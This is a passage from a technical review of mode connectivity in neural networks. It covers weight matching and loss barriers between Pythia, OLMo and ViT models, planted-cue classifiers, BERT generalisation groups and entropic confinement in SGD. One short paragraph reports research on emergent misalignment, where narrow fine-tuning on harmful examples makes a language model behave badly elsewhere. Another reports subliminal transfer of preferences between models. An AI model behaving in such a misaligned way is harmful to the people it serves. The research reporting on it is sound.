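Weight matching worked fairly well on the small ViTs, but it had almost no benefit here and raised two of the Pythia barriers. Most of the improvement over earlier learned matching comes from the one-sided version, and transforming both networks adds a smaller gain.

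That second gain is surprising, because transforming both networks adds no new possibilities. Rotating A by G_A and B by G_B gives averages that compute the same functions as those obtained by leaving A alone and rotating B by G_BG_Aᵀ. Li and Shen prove the same for the other symmetries. The one-sided method could therefore have found lines equivalent to those from dual matching, but they were harder to find by gradient descent.

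The changes inside the heads matter more for ViTs than for Pythia. Removing them raises the barrier from 0.82 to 1.48 for ViT-Base and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. For Pythia, the whole rise comes from the value-output changes, and removing only the query-key changes makes no difference.

### What a barrier of 0.18 means

A language model's loss is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to this loss, so a barrier of b multiplies perplexity by eᵇ compared with the ends of the line. Li and Shen report a "near-zero" barrier of 0.18 for Pythia-160M, which makes perplexity about 20% higher at the worst point on the line than at the ends.

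The next table gives perplexity on WikiText along lines between larger models, with Pythia-160M for comparison. HF-1.8B is a pair of models released by Hugging Face, and OLMo is a family of openly documented language models.

| Models | Raw barrier | Barrier after dual matching | Perplexity at the ends | Lowest in between | Highest in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 45.4 | 82.5 |
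| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 13.0 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 11.7 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 9.8 | 51.8 |

For OLMo-7B, the worst network on the line has more than four times the perplexity of the networks at its ends. Model size does not explain the differences in barrier height. Across the seven Pythia sizes that Li and Shen tested, the barrier was highest for the smallest model (0.86 at 14 million weights), lowest for the next smallest (0.06 at 70 million), and between 0.18 and 0.37 for the rest.

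On every line in the table, perplexity first falls well below its value at the ends, probably because matching trains the transformations on WikiText. The transformations cannot change the functions at the ends, but they can adapt the networks in between to this kind of text. The reported barrier thus compares networks tuned to WikiText with end networks that were not. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rises by 62% when measured from the lowest point on the line, compared with 20% when measured from the ends.

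Accuracy on other tasks fell far more than the barrier suggests. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the original Pythia-1B answered 83.9% correctly and the matched interpolated model 64.4%. On PIQA, which offers two answers to questions about everyday physical situations, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge this limitation and suggest that matching on more text might reduce these drops. The Pythia-160M run used about 400 million tokens.

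On the matched line between the two ViT-Large networks, ImageNet accuracy stayed above 69% at every tested point. On the raw line it fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The two original networks scored 85.8% and 83.0%, so the lowest accuracy on the matched line was about 15 points below their average. For ViT-Base and ViT-Small, the lowest accuracies on the matched line were 63.8% and 56.1%.

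### How alike the paired models were

The low Pythia barriers are between models with closely related training. In each pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a collection of English text with about 300 billion tokens, and the other on a version without near-duplicate documents, which has 207 billion. EleutherAI states that the two models of a given size have the same hyperparameters. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), all the models trained for 143,000 steps with the same batch size, so the second model in each pair went through its smaller collection almost one and a half times.

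The two models may also have shared their random starting weights. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.45 between the weights of an early version of the Pythia-2.8B pair, whereas Tian and colleagues found values close to 0 for image classifiers with different starting weights. This comparison is only weak evidence, because image classifiers have a different architecture and Li and Shen did not test Pythia-2.8B. But before any matching, the barrier for the Pythia-6.9B pair was about half as high as for the HF and OLMo pairs, which also suggests shared starting weights.

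Starting from the same weights can have effects that last long after training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave one Pythia-160M model a preference for an animal and trained another on number sequences that the first had generated. When the two models had the same starting weights but different data orders, the second model's preference exceeded that of every control model in 47% of runs. With different starting weights, this happened in fewer than 20% of runs.

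Better test pairs exist. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, explains that EleutherAI trained only one copy of each because training with 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million. The group has since released more copies, including versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in their starting weights or only in their data order. Matching these would show how much of the low barrier depends on having the same starting weights.

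Related training does not guarantee a low barrier. *OLMo* (2024) describes two training runs on different computer clusters, with small differences in batch size and nearly identical test results after two trillion tokens. The second model in Li and Shen's pair is called OLMo-7B-Twin-2T, so it probably comes from one of these runs. If so, the OLMo pair had the highest barrier among the large language models despite very similar training. The HF pair had a lower barrier, although one of its models was trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages. Li and Shen mention data, starting weights and the course of training as possible causes but do not settle on one.

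The networks within the ViT pairs differed more in their training. For ViT-Small and ViT-Base, one network was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image set, while the other was trained only on the standard ImageNet set. This difference may partly explain the higher ViT barriers.

### Networks that share most of their weights

Low-loss straight lines are easier to find between transformers that differ in only some of their weights. Tran and colleagues tested this by resetting some of a transformer's weights to random values and training only those, several times. When they reset the first attention layer, the lines between the resulting networks had low loss on image and text datasets of all sizes. When they reset the entire model, they found low-loss lines only on small datasets, and none on ImageNet, WikiText-103 or two other large text collections, even after searching extensively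 over the order of the attention heads.

These failures do not contradict Li and Shen's results. The matching method in the 2026 attention study compares weights without using the loss and does not rotate the residual stream. Li and Shen also found that matching by weights alone left high barriers in large models. As Tran and colleagues point out, there is no known way to certify that a matching is the best possible, so a low-loss line may exist even when a search fails to find one.

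In models with a single attention layer, aligning the inside of each head was essential. On four small image and text datasets, reordering the heads alone left, on average, 41% to 96% of the original barrier. Also applying invertible changes inside each head reduced this to 7% to 12%.

An earlier study by many of the same researchers examined mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one feed-forward network with several, called experts. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, write the output for an input x as

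Σ pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), where the proportions p are softmax(W₁x + b₁, …, Wₙx + bₙ)

Here Eᵢ is an expert, and Wᵢ and bᵢ form its gate, which determines its share of the output. In the sparse versions common in large language models, only the experts with the highest scores run.

Reordering the experts along with their gates leaves the network's output unchanged. So does adding the same vector to every Wᵢ and the same number to every bᵢ, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Under mild conditions, these are the only symmetries of the gating. This shift doesn't affect the barrier, because it shifts all the scores equally in each network on the line. Matching therefore only needs to align the order of the experts and of the units inside them.

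The method first pairs experts by the similarity of their gates or of their internal weights, then aligns the hidden units within each pair. Four experts have only 24 possible orders, so all of them can be checked. In 12-layer ViTs, the order it chose typically ranked between second and fifth, with a barrier almost as low as that of the best order. In smaller ViTs on CIFAR-10, matching reduced the barrier to between 4% and 11% of its original height.

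Low-loss lines appeared with both dense and sparse gating, and for models trained on ImageNet, WikiText-103 and the One Billion Word collection. But all the networks in a comparison came from one pretrained transformer, and only the newly inserted expert layers had trained separately, so the rest of each network, including its residual stream, already used the same coordinates. The experiments therefore show how to align experts within a shared network, but do not establish that a low-loss line connects two separately pretrained mixture-of-experts models.

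### What matching implies for the original weights

A matched line joins transformed copies of two networks. Whether it also gives a path between the originals depends on the transformations. Suppose that matching B to A required only a rotation of the residual stream, given by the matrix S in the Cayley transform. Then

G(t) = (I + tS)(I − tS)⁻¹, with t running from 0 to 1

turns B gradually into its matched copy, and the network computes the same function at every t. Following this curve and then the straight line gives a continuous path from the original B to A. The highest loss on the path is the same as on the line alone.

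The invertible changes inside the heads can also be made gradually, provided the determinants of M and N are positive. Zhao and colleagues found the same division by the sign of the determinant in networks without activation functions, and the sign also separates rotations from reflections in the residual stream.

Reordering the units of a feed-forward layer has no such intermediate stages. For example, a cycle that moves unit 1 to place 2, unit 2 to place 3 and unit 3 to place 1 is a rotation by 120 degrees about the diagonal of three-dimensional space. In the residual stream, this rotation could happen gradually. But in the feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each unit separately, so a network halfway through the rotation computes a different function.

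A continuous path from one order of attention heads to another must also change the layer's output somewhere along the way, because for almost all weights, head reorderings and the invertible changes are the only ways to alter an attention layer's weights without changing its function.

Dual learned matching first reorders both heads and feed-forward units, so its lines do not by themselves join the original Pythia or OLMo models. Another low-loss path may still connect the originals. For example, spare units can allow a layer to change its order with little or no increase in loss. Li and Shen did not look for such a path.

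This matters for claims about the shape of weight space, but not for merging models. Before averaging two networks, one can reorder the units of one network in a single step without changing its outputs.

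## Networks with equal loss that behave differently

Two networks can have the same loss on a dataset but reach their answers differently. In many photo collections the background helps predict the object, so one classifier can succeed by recognising shapes and another by recognising backgrounds. The two classifiers disagree only on unusual images, such as a cow on a beach. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether low-loss paths join such networks and whether the kind of path depends on what each network relies on.

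### Mechanistic similarity

Their definition treats each input as the product of independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone, for example by giving every image a random background. A network is invariant to an intervention A if its average loss stays the same,

L(D) = E_α[L(A(D, α))]

where D is the dataset and the average runs over every value α the factor can take. Two networks are mechanistically similar if, within a chosen set of interventions, they are invariant to exactly the same ones.

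If x₁ and x₂ both equal the target throughout the training data, the network f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has zero loss with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). Randomising x₂ doesn't change the predictions of the network with weights (1, 0), but it makes those of the other network random, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

Despite its name, the definition concerns behaviour, so networks with quite different internal workings count as similar if they are insensitive to the same factors. Whether two networks count as similar also depends on which interventions the researcher includes.

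### Classifiers with a planted cue

To control what a classifier relies on, Lubana and colleagues added an artificial cue to the images in three datasets:

- CIFAR-10 with a box of 3 × 3 pixels, whose position depends on the class
- CIFAR-100 with a box whose colour gives the first digit of the class number and whose position gives the second
- Dominoes, which joins each CIFAR-10 image to a clothing picture from the matching class of another dataset, Fashion-MNIST

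Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, so classifiers trained on images with a reliable cue added depend on that cue, while those trained on the original images ignore it. The researchers compared the two kinds on four versions of the test images: with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the cue kept but the picture replaced by one from another class.

The researchers then looked for paths between a classifier that used the cue and one that did not, with VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks. Accuracy on images with the cue dropped partway along the straight line between the two classifiers, even after the researchers reordered one network's units to match the other's. Accuracy on these images stayed high along the whole of a quadratic Bezier curve trained on images with the cue.

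The same curve was not flat on the other versions. When the cue was random, accuracy stayed high for the endpoint network that ignored the cue but was far lower for the one that relied on it. Any path between these two networks would show this difference, because the endpoints perform differently on those images.

### What a missing straight line indicates

Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if no straight low-loss line joins two solutions, even after allowing for symmetries, the two are mechanistically dissimilar. For their main evidence, they trained classifiers on images with the cue, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the cue. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one no longer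 relied on the cue.

At a small learning rate, a barrier appeared only if every original training image had carried a perfectly reliable cue. In that case, the original network had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so fine-tuning had to build a new way of classifying them.

The proof that accompanies the conjecture covers only the converse, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer: if two networks rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of their units gives a straight zero-loss line between them. The proof does not settle whether similar networks can also lack such a line. Two networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand seem to be an example, since both test the same two conditions on x₁ and x₂ but no reordering gives a low-loss line. They do not refute the conjecture, which is mainly about solutions that SGD finds. The conjecture is also hard to test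 in large networks, where researchers cannot check every reordering.

A low-loss line between two networks does not prove that they work alike. In the example with two inputs, every point between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the loss is zero all along the line, even though the networks at its two ends rely on different inputs. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, repeats the warning.

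### Removing reliance on the cue

Since ordinary fine-tuning often left the reliance on the cue in place, Lubana and colleagues designed a method that deliberately creates a barrier. Connectivity-based fine-tuning minimises

L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K) L_invariance

where K is the number of classes. L_clean is the usual loss on a small set of images without the cue. For L_barrier, the method picks a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the original ones, measures the loss there on images with the cue, and takes its distance from 1. Minimising this distance pushes the loss on the line up to about 1. L_invariance compares the network's last hidden layer on images with and without the cue, and adds up the squared distances between the class averages.

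The next table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The original training set had 47,500 images, 80% of them with the cue, and fine-tuning used 2,500 more images without it. The last column counts the class indicated by the cue as the correct answer. A classifier that ignores the cue should have similar scores in the first three columns and score 10%, the level of guessing, in the last.

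| Method | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Swapped picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 64.4 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
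| The same without L_barrier | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| The same without L_invariance | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |

On CIFAR-10, either extra term alone removed much of the reliance on the cue. On Dominoes, the version without L_invariance scored only 20% when the cue was present, because the network had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. A barrier can thus change how a network classifies without making it classify well.

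The full method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 69% with the cue, 35% without it and 23% with a random cue. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its two extra terms use the original images with the cue, while the other methods fine-tune only on the 2,500 clean images.

### Text classifiers that generalise differently

A planted cue makes the difference between networks unusually large. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that trained networks can fall into groups without one. They compared 100 copies of the language model BERT, all fine-tuned on sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer.

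A classifier can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences share words. The diagnostic set HANS contains pairs for which this shortcut fails, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog".

Juneja and colleagues measured the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between each pair of copies, and used these values to sort the copies into two groups. Lines within a group had low MNLI loss, while lines between the groups tended to have barriers. Average accuracy on MNLI was nearly equal, at 84.4% in the larger group and 83.9% in the smaller one. On the HANS pairs with shared words, accuracy was 30.1% in the larger group and 9.6% in the smaller one. The 12 copies in the smaller group treated sentences much like unordered collections of words. The larger group took more account of grammar, although it still got most of the HANS pairs with shared words wrong.

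A curve with nearly constant MNLI loss also joined the two groups, but loss on the HANS pairs peaked along it. Along the straight line between the groups, MNLI loss peaked but HANS loss did not.

The link between barriers and generalisation was weaker on other tasks and in another model. When the task was to spot duplicate questions, the groups differed more clearly on ordinary test data than on the diagnostic set. On a grammar task, only one of 48 copies stood apart from the rest, and it generalised better than they did. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups.

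### Evidence from newer language models

Juneja and colleagues suggested that longer pretraining might explain RoBERTa's results, but Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that more pretraining made fine-tuned copies of some language models more likely to end up with a barrier between them. They made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one and trained both on identical batches. When networks were trained from scratch, changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the finished copies. Pretrained models tolerated changes orders of magnitude larger, but their stability varied greatly between tasks.

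Adapting a language model may also leave most of how it works unchanged, as fine-tuning at small learning rates did for the classifiers with a planted cue. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models to nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or format. The models' internal signals shifted in mostly the same direction for every input. When only the part of the change shared by all inputs was kept, the models retained 86% of the improvement on average. That part is the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two inputs had to come from the original model.

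*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares the behaviour of small language models without measuring the barriers between them. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. For "The dog that can bark has slept", the rule of English grammar moves "has" to the front, while a simpler rule based on word order moves "can". On test sentences that separate the rules, six-layer models that differed only in their random seed mostly scored close to either 100% or 0%. Three-layer models trained on one of the same data mixtures instead clustered around 70%.

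Differences between seeds can also shrink with scale. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

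Some behaviours can be hard to find even among networks with equal loss. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule to look for solutions that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

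All these comparisons depend on the chosen test inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes a similarity measure that averages over a Gaussian distribution of inputs instead of a finite test set. The measure was applied to snapshots of a network learning modular addition, and it separated the stage when the network had memorised its examples from the later stage when it had learned the general rule.

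### Equal functions that learn differently

Even two networks with identical outputs on every input can respond differently to further training. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. If the target changes from x to 2x, gradient descent with very small steps changes the product at the rate

d(ab)/dt = −(a² + b²) L′(ab)

The factor a² + b² is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second, so the second network initially learns about 50 times faster.

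Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, worked out the same effect for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state forward. Their simplest network has N units, no activation function, and four lists of N weights: m for the input, u and v for the recurrent connections, and z for the output. Its function depends on only four products of these lists:

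z·m, z·u, v·m and v·u

Six other quantities, m·u, z·v and the squared lengths of the four lists, do not affect the output but do affect how gradient descent changes it. Ger and Barak call them loss-invisible. They built two networks that agreed on the first four quantities and differed in the other six. The networks had identical outputs, even with noise added to the input. When both trained on a new task, only one network's loss plateaued for a while.

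The loss-invisible quantities can also reflect past training, though not always. When Ger and Barak trained the linear network on task A, then B, then A again, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps certain combinations of the weights constant, as it does in ReLU networks. In the two-weight network the constant is a² − b², so once ab returns to its old value, a and b do too. With noise added to the targets, or with Adam, these combinations no longer stay constant, and the loss-invisible quantities can drift while the function stays almost the same.

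Networks with an activation function retained a record of their first task more easily. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identical networks. One of each pair learned to remember the sign of the latest pulse and the other to add up its inputs, then both learned the same third task. A simple classifier could tell which task a network had learned first from the quantities that do not affect the loss. A classifier using the quantities that determine the output did no better than chance when a little noise was added. These simulations tracked the ten quantities rather than full networks, and assumed weights with a Gaussian distribution and the simplest possible recurrent connections.

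Large language models also retain traces of their training order. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned in six stages, its average activations for each stage's material lay along a line in training order. The model could use this record in its answers, so the record is not loss-invisible in Ger and Barak's sense.

A pretrained model with lower loss can perform worse after fine-tuning, which matters because developers often choose between pretrained models by their loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares three versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, that differed only in weight decay during pretraining. The version with the least weight decay had the lowest loss, 2.61 compared with 2.62 and 2.71, but was the least accurate after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

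The choice of optimiser can have a similar effect. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that Muon reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but that AdamW models perform better after fine-tuning once the amount of pretraining data passes a certain point. The pattern may not hold when the fine-tuning data closely resemble the pretraining data. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* joined small AdamW and Muon models by a path of nearly constant loss, but such a path does not show that the two models would fine-tune equally well.

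## Why training does not drift along low-loss paths

SGD settles near one solution and rarely visits the points along a low-loss path to another, even though no loss barrier separates them. The weights keep moving during training because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute the confinement to this noise. They argue that the loss surface curves more sharply in the middle of a path than at its ends, and that the noise pushes the network away from sharp curvature.

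### How noise pushes a network towards flat regions

Their model has two weights, x and y, and the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley. The loss there is zero for every y, so the floor is level. The curvature of the walls at y is g(y). Noise keeps pushing the network off the floor, and the temperature T is the strength of that noise. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

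At a distance x from the floor, the loss has a slope of ½g′(y)x² in the direction of the valley. If x changes much faster than y, only the average of x² matters. For a given y this average is T/g(y), because steeper walls hold the network closer to the floor. The average force along the valley is therefore

F(y) = −½ g′(y) · T/g(y) = −d/dy [½T ln g(y)]

The network moves as if the floor had a height of ½T ln g(y), so it drifts towards flatter stretches even though the real floor is level. Physicists call this an entropic force, because it comes from random motion and disappears when T is zero. Di Carlo and colleagues give the height as T ln g(y), but their derivation drops a factor of ½, which changes the size of the force but not its direction. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the factor in a similar model.

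In the long run, the time the network spends at each y is proportional to 1/√g(y). For the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the curvature across the hyperbola of solutions is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The effective floor is therefore ½T ln 50, or about 2T, higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). As a result, the network spends about seven times as long near (1, 1) as on an equally long stretch near (10, 0.1).

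In this example, the path along the hyperbola from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10) is flattest in the middle, so noise would push a network from either end toward the middle. Noise confines networks to the ends of a path only if the middle is sharper than the ends, which has to be measured because the model doesn't determine it.

Changing the curvature in one direction has a modest effect, but the effects of many such changes add up. If the curvature doubles in each of 100 steep directions, the effective floor rises by 100 × ½T ln 2, or about 35T, and the time spent there falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. In *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, Wei and Schwab (2019) had already proved that when a valley has many steep directions, noise of equal strength in all of them lowers the product of their curvatures on average.

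### Curvature along connecting paths

Di Carlo and colleagues trained copies of Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and joined pairs of them with AutoNEB, which bends a chain of networks into a low-loss path. They then measured two properties of the Hessian along each path:

- its largest eigenvalue, which they found by multiplying a vector by the Hessian repeatedly until it settled on the most sharply curved direction
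- its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which they estimated from the gradients of individual examples

Both rose steeply towards the interior of the paths. On one path examined more closely, the leading eigenvalues all rose together, so the valley narrowed in many directions. However, the loss was often lower inside the path than at its ends.

Di Carlo and colleagues argue that falling loss alone does not explain why the surface gets sharper. The loss dropped only between the first and second pivots (the networks that make up the chain) and then stayed roughly constant, while the curvature kept rising.

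The choice of path is a more serious concern. The networks at the ends were produced by long, noisy training, which tends to select flat regions. AutoNEB searches for low-loss paths without considering curvature. A flatter path between the same networks may exist, since Garipov and colleagues found clearly different low-loss curves between one pair of networks. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods favour certain paths, but they found a similar rise in curvature along straight lines.

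### Releasing networks on a path

To observe the force directly, Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks at chosen points on one of these paths and resumed training. Ordinary SGD soon left the path and wandered off in other directions, so they used a modified procedure:

1. Take 15 ordinary SGD steps.
2. Move the network to the nearest point on the path.
3. Repeat.

The number of steps between returns to the path is a compromise. Returning after every step would remove the entropic force, because the network must take several steps away from the valley floor before the slope of the walls affects it. With too many steps, it would stray far from the path.

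The networks moved back to the ends of the path, and those released farther from the ends took longer. Near the end, they moved from the second pivot to the first, where the loss was higher, although a gradient of the loss alone would have pushed them the other way.

The speed of the return also depended on the noise, as the account predicts. Networks returned faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates. A larger learning rate also makes each step longer, so Di Carlo and colleagues compared runs by the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and networks with larger learning rates still returned faster. Networks also returned faster with Adam and with SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, than with plain SGD.

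The measured return time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the batch size should only double the return time, because the temperature T is inversely proportional to batch size. The uphill stretch near the end of the path may be one reason for the difference, since the time that random motion needs to climb a slope typically grows exponentially as the temperature falls.

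### Networks that share early training

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment with networks that share the first k epochs of training, and measured curvature along the straight lines between them. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the rise in curvature shrank more slowly than the loss barrier as k grew, and was still visible on lines where the loss was almost flat. ResNet-20 and the much deeper ResNet-110 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

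Di Carlo and colleagues compared the two barriers by dividing the highest value on the line by the lowest, once for the loss and once for the curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue. The loss ratio was larger at small k, and the curvature ratio was larger at large k. They conclude that the loss determines which region a network enters early in training, and that entropic forces become more important later.

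However, the point where one ratio overtakes the other is not necessarily the point where the entropic force becomes the stronger one, because doubling the loss and doubling the curvature may not push a network equally hard. The projected runs used only AutoNEB paths, so they do not show whether networks released on these straight lines would return to the ends.

### Whether training really stays in one place

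A network's weights keep moving long after its performance stops improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five convolutional networks that had already learned ImageNet. Over ten more epochs, the squared distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. Di Carlo and colleagues cite *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) as evidence of confinement, but it also describes networks diffusing along the bottom of the loss surface without crossing barriers.

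Wei and Schwab found that much of this movement follows a low-loss valley. They took snapshots of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 during training on CIFAR-10, then used gradient descent without noise to move each one to a nearby point of very low loss. Straight segments between successive points (2,700 for the ResNet and 4,020 for VGG-16) formed a path on which training loss stayed close to zero after the first few epochs. So training does drift along low-loss paths, but not along those that lead to another separately trained network.

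Training may fail to drift along low-loss paths even without entropic forces. A path is a single curve in a space with millions of dimensions, and a level loss does not push the network along it, so random motion would be very unlikely to reach another particular solution. This simpler explanation is consistent with how ordinary SGD left the path in the experiment. In the projected runs, however, networks confined to the path moved towards its ends instead of wandering in both directions. Testing a low-loss path with constant curvature would help to separate the two explanations, but Di Carlo and colleagues did not do this.

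Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, give another reason not to take the word "confinement" too literally. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with added random noise like that in the valley model. They looked for caging, in which a particle in a glass stays trapped in one spot for a long time before escaping, but found none. An entropic force can still bias the direction of movement without holding a network in one spot, and Di Carlo and colleagues describe crossing their barriers as extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

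### Noise in real training

The valley model assumes noise that is Gaussian, equally strong everywhere and independent from one step to the next. SGD noise has none of these properties exactly. It tends to be stronger in directions of high curvature, and successive batches are not independent. Training normally uses every example once per epoch, so if one batch pushes the weights too far one way, the other batches in that epoch must balance it. In *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kühn and Rosenow (2023) calculated the effect of this cancellation and checked the result on a small convolutional network.

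The table shows what different kinds of noise imply for the valley model, where c and k are constants.

| Noise | Average of x² | Effective height of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | T/g | ½T ln g |
| Proportional to curvature, steep directions | c | ½c g |
| Proportional to curvature, flatter directions, with cancellation | k g | ¼k g² |

In every row the effective height rises with g, because x² is never negative and so the average force, −½g′(y) times the average of x², points towards lower curvature whatever the noise distribution. The unrealistic assumptions therefore affect the size of the force more than its direction. In a real network, some directions may sharpen while others flatten, so the type of noise could also determine which way the network moves. This is less of a concern on the path that Di Carlo and colleagues examined closely, because the leading eigenvalues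 rose together there.

When the noise is proportional to curvature, there is almost none along the level floor, so the network drifts steadily towards flatter regions instead of wandering. The 1/√g rule for the time spent at each point then no longer applies.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021) proved in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that a version of this drift occurs when the learning rate η is very small. It takes on the order of 1/η² steps, so dividing the learning rate by ten multiplies the number of steps by about a hundred. When random errors are added to the targets, the network moves along the set of solutions in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian. If the noise is instead equal in all directions, the network wanders at random but also tends to lower the product of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues.

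Evidence from language models is limited and suggests a weak effect. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, at three learning rates. If noise had no effect on movement along the valley, runs with the same sum of learning rates over all steps and the same final rate should reach the same loss. The losses nearly matched, but were slightly lower with smaller learning rates, a sign that the valley narrows a little as training proceeds and that noise slows the descent. The runs covered only early training, and Liu and colleagues expect that the force could become stronger later. They did not examine paths between finished models.

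Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest that entropic barriers could keep training away from solutions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. They did not test this idea, but it would fit the overfitting that Gotmare and colleagues found along one connecting curve.

### Moving along a path on purpose

Moving a network into a sharper part of a path requires overcoming the entropic force or reducing the noise that causes it. Larger batches and smaller learning rates weaken the force. In Wei and Schwab's analysis, the drift disappears when every step uses the full training set, but this takes a lot of computation for large datasets. A method that calculates the next point on the path without noisy training steps avoids the force while the network is moving.

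A network can also be moved against this resistance. The layer-wise method of Tian and colleagues retrains the network with noisy SGD after each small move toward its target, and still brings it close. They did not measure curvature, so it is unclear how much resistance they met.

Noise can cause drift again once ordinary training resumes. The network is likely to drift little during a short period of fine-tuning at a small learning rate, but it may drift some distance during a long one. The direction depends on the loss used in that training. If the data come only from a new task, the noise tends to move the network toward weights where the new task's loss is flat, which may not preserve its outputs on old data.

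## Measuring distance in weight space by change in output

To keep a network's outputs steady while its weights change, researchers need to measure the length of a move in weight space by how much it changes the outputs on chosen data. The same small move can have a large effect at one point and none at another, so the rule for measuring length has to vary across weight space.

### Spaces with a local rule for length

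A Riemannian manifold is a smooth space with a rule for measuring length that can vary from point to point. On a map of the Earth in latitude and longitude, for example, one degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator but only half that at 60 degrees north. Finding the length of a route therefore requires converting each short piece using the scale at its latitude, then adding up the results.

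The rule for length is the metric. In weight space it is a matrix G(θ) at each point θ, and the squared length of a small step δ is δᵀG(θ)δ. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, this is ordinary distance. A path θ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, has length

∫₀¹ √(θ′(t)ᵀ G(θ(t)) θ′(t)) dt

where θ′(t) gives the direction and speed of movement at t.

### The output metric

For a fixed input x, a small step δ changes a network's outputs by approximately

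f(x, θ + δ) − f(x, θ) ≈ J(x)δ

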